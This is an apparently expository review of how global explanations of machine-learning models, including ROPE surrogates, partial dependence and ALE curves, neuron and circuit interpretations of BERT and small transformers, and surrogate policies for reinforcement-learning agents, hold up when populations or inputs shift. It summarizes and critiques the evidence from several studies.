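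The team compared its own method, ROPE (robust post hoc explanations), with MUSE, LIME and SHAP. ROPE fits either one explanatory model for everyone or one for each cluster of similar people. These explanatory models are logistic regressions or decision sets, which are unordered lists of rules. MUSE explains a model with two-level if-then rules. LIME and SHAP were made global with submodular pick, so each new person gets the local formula of the nearest representative case. The table gives fidelity in the original place and in the new one for a five-layer neural network.

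| Explanation | Bail | School | Health | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.79 → 0.61 | 21–23% |
| LIME | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.69 | 15–19% |
| SHAP | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.68 | 12–18% |
| ROPE, one logistic regression | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.70 → 0.68 | 0–3% |
| ROPE, one decision set | 0.64 → 0.61 | 0.65 → 0.63 | 0.73 → 0.69 | 3–5% |
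| ROPE, a logistic regression per cluster | 0.79 → 0.74 | 0.70 → 0.69 | 0.82 → 0.76 | 1–7% |
| ROPE, a decision set per cluster | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.78 | 3–7% |

Boosted trees, random forests and support vector machines gave similar results, with falls of 14–25% for MUSE, 11–19% for LIME and SHAP, and 1–4% for ROPE.

The relative fall in fidelity favors explanations that start with low fidelity. ROPE's single logistic regression lost nothing on the school data, but its fidelity of 0.57 in the new district only equals LIME's and is below SHAP's. These scores are also low in absolute terms. With two labels, always predicting the more common one matches at least half the cases, so a fidelity of 0.57 is a skill of at most 0.14, and MUSE's 0.51 is a skill of at most 0.02. The version of ROPE with a decision set per cluster is stronger evidence for the method, because it had the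 highest fidelity in every original place and was 0.09 to 0.12 ahead of the best rival in every new one.

The comparison lacks two controls. The score in the original place comes from the same rows that the team used to build the explanation, so the drop in score combines the effects of overfitting and the change of population. A score on fresh rows from the same state would have separated the two effects. The team also didn't fit ordinary logistic regressions or decision sets to the same clusters, so some of ROPE's lead may come from the clusters rather than from its robust objective. By the reasoning of the previous section, the three pairs of places count as only three cases, even though each pair was tested with four black boxes.

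### Optimizing for the worst case

An ordinary surrogate minimizes its average disagreement with the black box on one population. ROPE instead minimizes the disagreement on the worst of a set of shifted populations:

$$\hat g = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(g(X+\delta), f(X+\delta)\big)\big].$$

Each shift $\delta$ changes every row's features by the same amounts, for example by adding one prior arrest. The set $\Delta$ limits how far any one feature may move and how far all of them may move in total, so it favors shifts in a few features. Finding the worst shift for a whole population is hard, so ROPE uses the worst shift for each row separately, which gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. For logistic regressions, ROPE repeatedly uses a linear approximation to find the shift that most increases a row's loss, then adjusts the coefficients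 to reduce the loss there. For decision sets, it samples shifts at random and counts a rule as wrong if the black box disagrees with it under any of them.

This objective detects the wrong explanation in the counterexample. If both features are standard normal and $x_1$ rises by one standard deviation while $x_2$ stays the same, the two rules disagree on 34% of cases.

Lakkaraju and colleagues also prove a guarantee about single features that ordinary fidelity doesn't give. Suppose the largest absolute error within $\Delta$, averaged over rows, is at most $\varepsilon$. If only one feature changes, and the change stays within $\Delta$, the surrogate's response differs from the black box's by at most $2\varepsilon$ on average, because the average error is at most $\varepsilon$ both before and after the change. The false house-price surrogate overstates the effect of one more unit of rooms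 by 1.8, so its $\varepsilon$ can't be below 0.9.

The drawback is that changing one feature alone creates the impossible houses described earlier. A small tree has few splits, and fitting it to this objective may use some of them to match the black box's behavior on inputs that will never occur.

### Controlled shifts and known models

Real places differ in many ways at once, so the team also simulated one kind of shift at a time. They drew 5,000 rows with two to ten normally distributed features, trained a neural network, built the explanations, and then changed the correlations, means or variances. Across 100 runs, ROPE's fidelity fell by less than 10% when correlations changed. MUSE's fell most, closely followed by LIME's and SHAP's. When means or variances changed, the drops for LIME and SHAP were closer to ROPE's than to MUSE's.

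These simulations have little bearing on real models because the labels were random, so a network trained on them could learn only noise. Some of the described populations are also impossible. The team drew a single correlation between −1 and 1 and applied it to all pairs of features, but ten features can't all have pairwise correlations below −0.11.

In another test, the team used a readable model as the black box, trained it on data from one place, and built the explanation from data from the other. For a logistic regression on the bail data, the distance between the explanation's coefficients and the true ones was 2.7 for ROPE and 4.3 to 4.4 for SHAP and LIME. When the black box was a decision set, ROPE recovered 6.2 of its rules and MUSE recovered 4.4. This is a good test because the right answer is known, but it again lacks the obvious baseline. If the black box is a logistic regression,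 an ordinary logistic regression fitted to its log-odds recovers the coefficients exactly on any population where no feature is a linear combination of the others.

The study appears to have no direct replication from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work is *ShapShift* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026), which explains why a model's average prediction differs between two populations. It grows a surrogate tree and attributes the difference to changes in how the population is distributed across the leaves. The tree can't account for changes in the model's average prediction within a leaf, so *ShapShift* reports that part as unexplained. For example, if houses in a new town have one standard deviation more floor area but the same numbers of rooms, the house-price model's average prediction rises by 2. A tree that splits only on rooms leaves all of that rise unexplained.

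Researchers compared people with low and high family risk in a diabetes dataset. An ordinary ten-leaf surrogate of a neural network left 73% of the difference between the groups unexplained, although they had grown it on data from both. A tree grown to reduce the unexplained part left 8.1%. Across 250 comparisons between US states and years in census data, explanations based on eight-leaf trees left less than 6% unexplained on average for every type of model. These trees describe a shift after it has happened. They aren't evidence that a tree built in one state would describe the model in another. A leaf can also have the same average prediction in both populations while individual predictions inside it vary widely.

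### Effect curves when the data or the model changes

An effect curve can change when the population changes, even if the model doesn't. *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) uses a model that outputs 1 when $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same sign and 0 otherwise. At any nonzero $x_1$, the height of the PDP is the share of the population whose $x_2$ has the same sign as that $x_1$. The curve is flat at 0.5 if $x_2$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, but it jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 at $x_1 = 0$ if $x_2$ is spread evenly between −1 and 3.

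They prove a limit on this movement. For a model whose predictions never exceed $B$ in absolute value,

$$\big|\mathrm{PD}_j(x) - \mathrm{PD}'_j(x)\big| \le 2B \cdot d_{TV}(p, p'),$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are the distributions of the other features in the two populations. The total variation distance $d_{TV}$ is the share of one population that an analyst would have to replace to obtain the other. For a model that outputs probabilities, the limit can be halved to $d_{TV}$ itself, because subtracting ½ from every prediction leaves the difference between the curves unchanged and reduces $B$ to ½. In the example, the distance is 0.5 and the curve moves by 0.25.

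With many features, the limit quickly becomes too loose to help. If one normally distributed feature's average moves by half a standard deviation, the distance is 0.20. If the averages of ten independent features each move that much, it is 0.57, and a limit of 57 percentage points barely constrains a predicted probability. For ALE, the limit depends on the model's steepest slope and grows from left to right along the curve. This limit doesn't cover tree ensembles, because their predictions jump.

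It is more useful to know which changes affect which curve. As with sampling noise, the other features affect the shape of a PDP only through interactions, so the house-price model's curves keep their shape in every population. For the earlier example $f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$, the centered curves for $x_1$ are:

| Population | PDP | ALE |
|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ averages 0, correlation 0.9 | $x_1$ | $x_1 + 0.45(x_1^2 - 1)$ |
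| $x_2$ averages 0, correlation 0 | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |
| $x_2$ averages 1, correlation 0.9 | $2x_1$ | $2x_1 + 0.45(x_1^2 - 1)$ |

Changing the correlation alters only the ALE curve, while changing the average of $x_2$ alters both curves. Every curve in the table is correct for its own population.

Baniecki and colleagues measured such changes on neural networks for tabular data. They disturbed the data used to compute the curves, either with random noise or with an algorithm that searched for the most damaging change. The search could usually change the curves drastically on a diabetes dataset, but often could not on a synthetic one. PDPs were more robust on average than plots that average predictions only over rows near a given value. The results of the search matter mainly when whoever chooses the rows would benefit from a particular curve.

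Baniecki and colleagues also added noise to the networks' weights, one layer after another. A curve that describes the model should change when the model does, but on many of the six datasets the ALE curves changed much less than the other two kinds. They regard this as a failed test. The result is a reason for caution about ALE but doesn't prove a fault, because noise in the weights may change the general level of predictions more than the slopes that ALE measures. Comparing centered curves of each kind would settle whether this explains the difference.

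Some black-box models are updated with every new observation. *iPDP* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2023) keeps a partial dependence plot current by averaging the old curve with the newest row's curve, which gets weight $\alpha$. What the paper calls "real drift" changes how the outcome depends on the inputs, so the model has to relearn and the old curve becomes wrong. "Virtual drift" changes only the inputs, and the plot has to move to their new range. A small $\alpha$ makes the curve smooth but slow to adapt. With $\alpha = 0.01$, about 37% of the curve still comes from versions of the model that predate a sudden change 100 rows after it happens.

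### Whether an explanation has to hold elsewhere

A lender that operates in one state could reasonably object that its explanation need not work in another. *Explaining Machine Learning Models using Entropic Variable Projection* (2018) argues more generally that evaluating a model at all possible points makes no sense, because its inputs must follow the distribution it learned from. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) similarly defines a surrogate's faithfulness on a stated "use set".

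The objection is right about claims that an explanation agrees with the model. If the risk team claims that its tree matches the model on small loans this autumn, a failure on mortgages doesn't refute that. But the objection doesn't protect claims about which features the model uses. If the model uses postcode rather than income, the claim that it uses income is false, even in a state where the two are perfectly correlated. The error matters there too, because an applicant who gets a raise will see no change in the decision, and an auditor who checks the explanation for discrimination by neighborhood will find none.

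The use set also rarely stays fixed. Interest rates change, lenders advertise to new customers, and people apply what they learned from an explanation in places its makers didn't intend. *Transferable XAI* (2026) cites studies by Bauer and colleagues in which what users learned from explanations affected their other decisions. Burger allows for such changes by letting the evaluation distribution differ from the one used to fit the surrogate. The analyst therefore needs to test only the populations where someone will plausibly rely on the explanation, and any that would distinguish the features it names from their close substitutes.

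### Choosing the shifts

Natural splits by place, year or sales channel are the first to test on, because they contain combinations of changes that analysts may not think to simulate. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) provides a benchmark of such shifts, and the census data that Bewley and colleagues used cover every US state over five years. If the black box is fixed, only changes in the inputs can affect a surrogate's fidelity to it. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) separates these from changes in the outcome for given inputs, which can make the black box less accurate but can't change how often it agrees with the surrogate unless someone retrains the black box.

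Comparing averages is a poor way to decide whether two populations differ enough to be worth testing. Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, give an example with one feature, whose value is −1 or 1 in one population and −2 or 2 in the other, with equal chances. Both populations average zero, but the rules "yes above 1.5" and "yes above 2.5" agree on everyone in the first and on only half of the second. Which statistics the analyst needs to compare depends on the models. For two linear formulas and squared error, the means, variances and correlations are enough. For two trees, the analyst needs the share of people in each region where a leaf of one overlaps a leaf of the other. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes that checking one feature at a time also misses a change in correlation that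 leaves each feature's own distribution intact.

If no natural split contains the change of interest, the analyst can reweight the real test rows. *Entropic Variable Projection* finds the weights that give a feature a chosen average, variance or correlation while staying as close as possible to the original data. This creates no impossible data points and needs no new queries, but it works only for small changes. Moving the average of a normally distributed feature by one standard deviation leaves 10,000 rows with about as much information as 3,700, and moving it by two leaves about as much as 180. Correlations are even harder to change. Starting from a correlation of 0.9, the weights have a finite variance only down to about 0.8. The false house-price surrogate still scores 0.70 there, so the analyst needs data on houses in which rooms and area vary separately to see it fail.

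The alternative to reweighting points is to move them, as ROPE does. *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (2026) compared the two approaches on census data. Both showed more positive predictions as average age rose. But only moving points showed a peak around middle age, and reweighting gave larger effects for working hours, so a result that appears under only one approach is suspect.

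Synthetic shifts also need a stated strength. *TAFFY* (2026) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and treats 0.1 as mild. A divergence of 0.1 is enough to change an even split between two labels to about 72 to 28, or to move the average of a normally distributed feature by 0.45 standard deviations.

Each test should produce three scores: the explanation's fidelity on fresh rows from its own population, its fidelity on the new population, and the fidelity of the same kind of explanation refitted there. Suppose the correlation between rooms and area falls from 0.9 in the original town to 0.5 in a new one. The fidelity of the surrogate based on rooms drops from 0.85 to 0.27, and refitting the surrogate in the new town raises it only to 0.40. Most of the drop occurs because rooms are a poor substitute for area in the new town, which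 no choice of coefficients can fix. Without the refitted score, the analyst can't tell whether the explanation is out of date or its form is unsuitable.

For the invented lender and its eight-leaf tree, a reasonable plan might be:

| Shift | Test rows | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Later months | Each month's new applications | Managers will keep using the tree after November |
| New state | Applications from a state the lender has just entered | Managers there will read the same tree |
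| Downturn | The original test rows, reweighted so that average card utilization is 0.45 standard deviations higher | A recession could begin before the next review |
| Separated features | Applicants with high incomes and low credit limits, or the reverse | The tree splits on income, and the model may be using credit limits |

The team should apply the tolerances from its original claim to each row of the table. If the tree fails in the new state, the team can refit it for that state or tell managers not to use it there. If it fails on the applicants whose income and credit limit diverge, the team should test which feature the model uses by changing them one at a time and querying the model again.

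## Testing explanations of neural networks on new inputs

The explanations tested so far treat the model as a black box. An analyst can also describe what one part of a neural network does, for example that a certain neuron responds to song titles. A neuron is one of the numbers the network computes on the way to its output, and its value for a given input is called its activation. The description is a global explanation of that part because it is meant to hold for every input. But analysts base it on a sample of inputs that they run through the network, known as a probe dataset, and it may hold only for that sample.

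### What a neuron seems to respond to

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the last layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model and looked at the ten sentences from each collection that most activated a given neuron. For neuron 221, the top questions from the website Quora asked what a song meant. The top sentences from one set of Wikipedia passages began with a date and described an event, such as an air battle in 1940. In the top sentences from novels, someone took an object out of a briefcase or a pocket. A description of the neuron based on any one of these three collections would have been clear, but it would have failed on the other two.

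Neuron 221 was not unusual, since the neurons they checked showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Annotators also judged sets of ten sentences without knowing how the team had chosen them. Two annotators agreed on a pattern in 20 of 25 sets that strongly activated a neuron, but in only 4 of 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences. They also agreed on a pattern in 27 of 33 sets that scored high in a random direction, which is an arbitrary weighted sum of all 768 neurons in the layer. A visible pattern in the sentences that activate a neuron is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that neuron to represent anything.

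Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences get similar activations, so the ten most extreme sentences in any direction tend to be neighbors that share a topic. Each collection occupies its own region of activation space, so the neighbors at the extreme differ from one collection to the next. Some directions did have a stable meaning. For 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs in a single collection, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. This held in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs; chance alone would produce almost none.

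*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results may avoid the illusion, partly because its prompts came from a large mixture of text collections and each neuron's top prompts came from at least two of them. This is somewhat reassuring, but pooling collections can also hide the problem. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top ten activations from two collections, the ranges did not overlap in 62% of cases. In those cases, a pooled top ten would have come entirely from one collection. It is safer to list the top inputs from each collection separately.

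Explanations of image networks had the same weakness. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained one network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They used two sets of photographs, ADE20k and Pascal, in which people had labeled the objects. They first fitted a surrogate that predicts the network's output from the objects in the picture. The surrogate for "hockey arena" relied on grandstands, goals and ice rinks when fitted with ADE20k, but on playthings and roads when fitted with Pascal. They then used NetDissect, a method that labels each neuron with the concept that best matches its activations. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different labels from the two datasets, including one labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

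Explanations from different probe datasets differ partly because each can use only the concepts in its own dataset. For example, dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal photographs and 0.5% of those in ADE20k, and the explanation of corn fields included "dog" only when Pascal was the probe dataset.

A third method, TCAV, trains a linear classifier to find the direction in the network's activations that corresponds to a concept. For 32 concepts, the directions from the two datasets had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, although each direction identified its concept well in its own dataset. This low similarity is weaker evidence than the neuron labels, because if two neurons carry nearly the same information, one classifier can use the first and the other the second. The two directions will then be perpendicular even though both work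 on both datasets. Applying each direction to the other dataset's photographs would show whether it works there.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. Such a dataset works well for describing the network in normal use, but it does not show whether the description holds for unusual inputs.

### Simplified transformers

BERT and most current language models are transformers, networks that read text as a sequence of tokens, such as words or brackets. Their attention heads carry information between tokens. In a model that reads from left to right, a head compares a query vector $q_i$ at position $i$ with the key vector $k_j$ of each position up to $i$, and gives position $j$ the weight

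$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l)}.$$

Analysts often plot these vectors in two or three dimensions to see what an attention head attends to. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested such simplifications in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024) by putting the simplified vectors back into the network and checking whether its predictions changed. The resulting surrogate differs from the original network in only one head.

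They simplified the vectors in two ways, both fitted to 1,000 training sequences. One keeps only the few dimensions along which the vectors vary most. The other sorts the vectors into clusters and replaces each vector with the center of its cluster. A third simplification, one-hot attention, instead changes the attention weights, giving all the weight to the highest-scoring token. It doesn't depend on any data.

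The network had two layers with one head each. It learned to close brackets in sequences with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The test covered brackets that close at least ten positions after they open. To close these correctly, the network must find the most recent bracket that is still open. Its first layer appears to compute the nesting depth, and its second layer uses the depth to find the right bracket. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer.

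| Test sequences | Original network's accuracy | Few dimensions or clusters | One-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar bracket structures | 100% | Nearly the same predictions | Nearly the same predictions |
| New structures, up to ten deep | Almost 100% | Clear disagreement, more errors | Nearly the same predictions |
| Deeper nesting | About 75% | Clear disagreement, more errors | Some disagreement, slightly fewer errors |

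Four dimensions were enough for nearly 100% agreement on familiar structures. An analyst who tested only those structures would have accepted the four-dimensional explanation and then predicted failures on new structures that the original network handles almost perfectly. The familiar test sequences were also much shorter than the training sequences, which could have made the network's behavior on them easier to imitate, so the team split the new structures by length to separate the effect of length from the effect of novel structure.

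The errors suggest that the simplification loses detail about depth. The reduced vectors distinguish odd depths from even ones more clearly than they distinguish exact depths. A head that could only distinguish odd from even would still pick the right bracket in simple sequences such as `([][])`, where only the round bracket opens at an odd depth. In more complicated sequences such as `([{}])`, it would wrongly pick the curly bracket, which opens at depth 3, also odd, and is more recent. Friedman and colleagues expect that fitting the clusters to deeper sequences as well would help. They also warn that the simplification may drop a feature because it varies little, even though the network needs it on harder inputs.

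One-hot attention made the opposite error. Suppose the correct bracket scores 3 points higher than every other token. The original network gives it 67% of the weight when there are 10 other tokens but only 33% when there are 40, while one-hot attention gives it 100% in both cases. On deep sequences, the original network sometimes fails because it puts the most weight on the correct bracket but too much on the other tokens. The simplified network makes fewer mistakes because it doesn't have this flaw. This makes it a worse explanation, since anyone who relied on it would overestimate how well the original network handles deep nesting.

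The team then trained larger transformers, with four layers of four heads, to predict the next character of Java functions. When they reduced one head at a time to a few dimensions, the simplified network agreed with the original more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. Deeper nesting in Java made no noticeable difference to agreement, perhaps because real code contains other clues to the right bracket. The gap between Java and the other languages was largest when the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. Simplifying one head cut agreement on repeated names to 75% for Java and to as little as 61% for the other languages, a difference that an average over all characters would have mostly hidden.

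The networks were small, and the team simplified only one head at a time. Interpretations of larger circuits simplify many parts at once, which could widen the gaps.

### Predicting which rule a model will follow

An analyst may also want to know in advance how a model will treat unfamiliar inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of round brackets as true or false. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ of $n$. Two rules fit the training data perfectly:

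$$\text{counting: } o(n) = c(n), \qquad \text{nesting: } o(n) = c(n) \text{ and } o(j) \ge c(j) \text{ for every } j.$$

Every training string satisfies both the counting rule and the nesting rule, or neither. The string `)(` satisfies only the counting rule, so strings like it reveal which rule a model has learned. All 270 models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. On the new ones, 66 models always followed the counting rule and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Another 18 only checked whether the first bracket was an opening one, although they did not use this shortcut on familiar strings.

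The team then looked inside the models for a sign of the nesting rule, using only familiar strings. In some heads, the attention weights at the end of the string separate the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones from all the others. Among the two- and three-layer models with such a head, 96% mostly followed the nesting rule on new strings. Of the models that mostly followed the rule on new strings, 32% had no such head.

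A second test measured how well several predictors ranked held-out models. The scores are areas under the ROC curve, where random guessing scores 0.5.

| Predictor | Random held-out models | Models with an unseen combination of settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of such a head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Summary statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The settings are the number of layers, the number of heads and the weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. If similar models are available for comparison, the settings alone predict which rule a model learns better than the attention does. The attention is useful when the combination of layers and weight decay is new, but that column is based on only six combinations. The results in the first column also look better than they should, because a third of the models have one layer, and those never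 have the relevant attention head and never learn the nesting rule.

Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 transformers that turn English statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model should move the main auxiliary verb ("does") to the front, but it might move the first one ("doesn't") instead. Having an attention head that focuses on the main auxiliary in familiar sentences predicted that a model would follow the correct rule, with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.85. Since 59 models had the head, these figures imply that 45 of them followed the correct rule, as did 8 of the 20 models without it. Predicting the correct rule for every model would therefore be right for 67% of them. Using the head to predict raises this to 72%, a skill of only 0.15.

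### Why prediction does not prove faithfulness

Next, the team forced all heads in the bracket models to spread their attention evenly, which removes the pattern. If the pattern carried out the nesting rule, the models should then have followed the rule less often. This happened in models with heads that give more weight to positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones. Models with heads whose weighting depends on the last bracket followed the rule more often after the change. In the question models, removing the pattern had almost no effect.

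Li and colleagues conclude that an internal pattern can predict a rule without implementing it, and can even work against it. The question models support the first claim. The evidence for the second comes from sorting heads by their behavior on the new strings. When the team sorts heads by their behavior on familiar strings, as it did to make the predictions, removing the attention tends to weaken the nesting rule for both types. So the heads used for prediction were not, on the whole, working against the rule. The two sortings may give different results because a quarter of the heads of the second type switch to the first type's behavior on new strings.

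Even so, the study undermines the idea that successful prediction proves an explanation faithful. Its predictions support the claim that models with this head usually follow the nesting rule, which is about a population of models. A correct prediction is only weak evidence that the head makes a particular model reject badly nested strings, because that is a claim about the model's mechanism. The surrogate that used rooms in place of floor area also predicted well without being true. A failed prediction is more informative, because an explanation that gives the wrong output on new inputs is wrong about the model on those inputs.

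Interventions can mislead too. Activation patching copies part of a network's activation from one input into its run on another and checks whether the output changes to match. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can implicate a direction that the network does not normally use. Suppose a layer has two coordinates. The first is 1 for input A and −1 for input B, but nothing later in the network reads it. The second would change the output, but it is 0 for both inputs. An analyst patches from A to B along the diagonal direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$:

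$$(-1, 0) + \big(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big)\,v = (-1,0) + (1,1) = (0,1).$$

The patch has set the second coordinate to 1, which changes the output by activating a pathway that neither input uses. This makes $v$ appear to carry the relevant information when it may not. Makelov and colleagues found such misleading directions in real language models, but they also found a direction in another part of the model that passed further checks.

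Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, therefore want researchers to treat interpretations as hypotheses that should predict when a model will generalize, when it will fail and which interventions would change its behavior. They recommend controlled shifts that preserve the proposed mechanism but break the shortcuts that could imitate it, as the string `)(` does for the two bracket rules. They also point out that some methods produce plausible explanations of untrained networks, which makes an untrained network a useful baseline.

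Requiring both prediction and intervention is sensible because each test can catch errors that the other misses. An attention pattern that accompanies a behavior without causing it can pass the prediction test but should fail the intervention test. A dormant pathway passes the intervention test but should help little in predicting what the network does without intervention.

### Tests on language models

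Some evidence suggests that mechanisms confirmed by intervention predict a model's behavior on new inputs better than other internal signals do. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether a language model would answer altered inputs correctly. One of their five tasks asks whether an item's price lies between two bounds, and an altered version replaces the dollar sign with a lira sign. They found the part of the activations that carries a key intermediate result on familiar inputs. For each new input, they copied that part into runs on familiar inputs and checked whether the model still gave the answer it had given to the new input. If it did, they predicted that the answer was correct.

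This method improved the average area under the ROC curve by 13.84% over earlier ones. It requires a task whose solution researchers already at least partly understand. It also finds the relevant activations with the same kind of search that Makelov and colleagues showed can pick out dormant pathways. Its success on altered inputs suggests that, in these cases, the search mostly found activations the network actually uses.

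Several 2026 studies tested circuits, small subsets of a network's parts that are supposed to perform a task. The usual score switches off everything outside the circuit $C$ and measures how much of the full model's behavior remains:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one, $G$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with the whole circuit switched off as well. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) found circuits in three small models for one version of a task and scored them on another version. Of 136 pairs of versions, circuits transferred in both directions for 43, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In one task, the model reads which object is in which box and then names the object in a given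 box. The circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

Each of the 136 pairs was tested in both directions, and 172 of the 272 transfers (63%) succeeded. Because 101 of the pairs are versions of the box task, this is not a general success rate. In a simpler task, completing a repeated sequence, all nine pairs transferred in both directions.

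Rai and colleagues also showed that a circuit with a high score may not be a single mechanism. A circuit for addition scored −0.17 on the box task, and a circuit for the box task scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. Nearly all of its connections came from the two separate circuits, but an analyst who saw only the combined circuit might take it for one shared mechanism.

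How a circuit performs on other tasks matters too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five language models. With circuits built from large components, a typical task's circuit covered 89% of the components that mattered for a single example. But switching off a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than switching off another task's circuit. Circuits built from single neurons were specific to their tasks but covered only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for a single example. These figures come from one method of finding circuits. A second method found circuits that had little in common with the first method's. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped less than the first method's circuits for two different tasks.

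The circuit with the better faithfulness score doesn't always perform better on new examples. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size. In one setting, when the circuit with the better faithfulness score performed worse on held-out examples, the gap averaged 11.75 percentage points. That average covers only these misranked pairs, so it doesn't measure how often misranking occurred.

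The circuit studies used small models, much less capable than the strongest of 2026. A competition at the NeurIPS 2026 conference, the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), uses more capable ones. Entrants receive a hard mathematics problem and a model that solves it, and predict whether the model would still be right on altered versions of the problem, for example with different numbers. In early trials with one model, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations was right 58% of the time, and one based on its confidence while reasoning was right 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores varied across test folds by about 8 and 10 points respectively, so the first is barely distinguishable from guessing. The organizers scheduled the final results for December 2026.

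A high score in the contest will show that an entry predicts well, but not necessarily that it captures the model's internal mechanism, because the rules let entrants use output probabilities and other black-box statistics as well as activations. The test set's roughly 240 cases come from only 30 problems, so they are not independent, just as repeated splits of one dataset are not. An accuracy of 70% could therefore have a standard error of up to 8 percentage points, instead of the 3 expected if the cases were independent.

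## Testing explanations of agents across environments

Unlike in the tests so far, an explanation's mistake on one input can affect the next when the model is an agent, a program that acts repeatedly in an environment such as a video game. In reinforcement learning, as described in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), the agent observes a state, chooses an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. Its policy maps states to actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase the return, the total reward over an episode such as one game. The policy is often a neural network, and a common global explanation of it is a surrogate policy, such as a decision tree. Because a policy's actions determine which states it meets next, a surrogate that plays the game itself can reach states that the original never would.

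### Whose states to test on

The fidelity of a surrogate policy is usually the share of states in which it picks the same action as the original policy. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* points out that this share depends on where the states come from. They can be states the original policy visits, states the surrogate reaches when it acts, or states chosen for a particular question, such as those just before a crash.

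Suppose a self-driving car goes straight unless a gust of wind pushes it off center, which happens in 2% of time steps. The original policy corrects each gust at once. The surrogate is "always go straight", so it agrees with the original in 98% of the states that the original visits. If the gusts are independent, the chance that the two agree throughout a trip of 100 steps is

$$0.98^{100} \approx 0.13.$$

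When the surrogate drives, it misses the first gust and stays off center, where the original would steer at every step and the surrogate never does. Its expected agreement on its own states is

$$\frac{1}{100}\sum_{t=1}^{100} 0.98^t \approx 0.42.$$

The same surrogate has a fidelity of 98% or 42%, depending on which agent is driving. If errors were independent, a 90% chance of full agreement over 100 steps would require about 99.9% agreement per step, but real errors are rarely independent. For example, if gusts occurred at every step of 2% of trips and never in the rest, the surrogate would agree with the original throughout 98% of trips.

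A claim about how the agent behaves in use should be tested on the states the original agent visits. The states the surrogate visits matter if someone intends to run the surrogate, and they show how it fails. However, agreement on those states can overstate how closely the surrogate matches the original. For example, if the surrogate gets stuck in a corner that the original could not escape either, the two may agree perfectly from then on.

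### Agreement and reward

Agreement also doesn't determine how well a surrogate performs. If the car earns one point for every centered step, the surrogate earns 42% of the original's return. If the car drifted back to the center by itself after each missed gust, the surrogate would earn 98%, even though its agreement with the original on the original's states would be the same.

*Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* collects examples from before 2021. In one study of simulated driving, the largest trees matched the original agent's actions on more than 99.9% of unseen test states, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. In another study, a tree that imitated a Mario player leveled off at a reward about 30% below the player's, and doubling the tree's size did not improve it.

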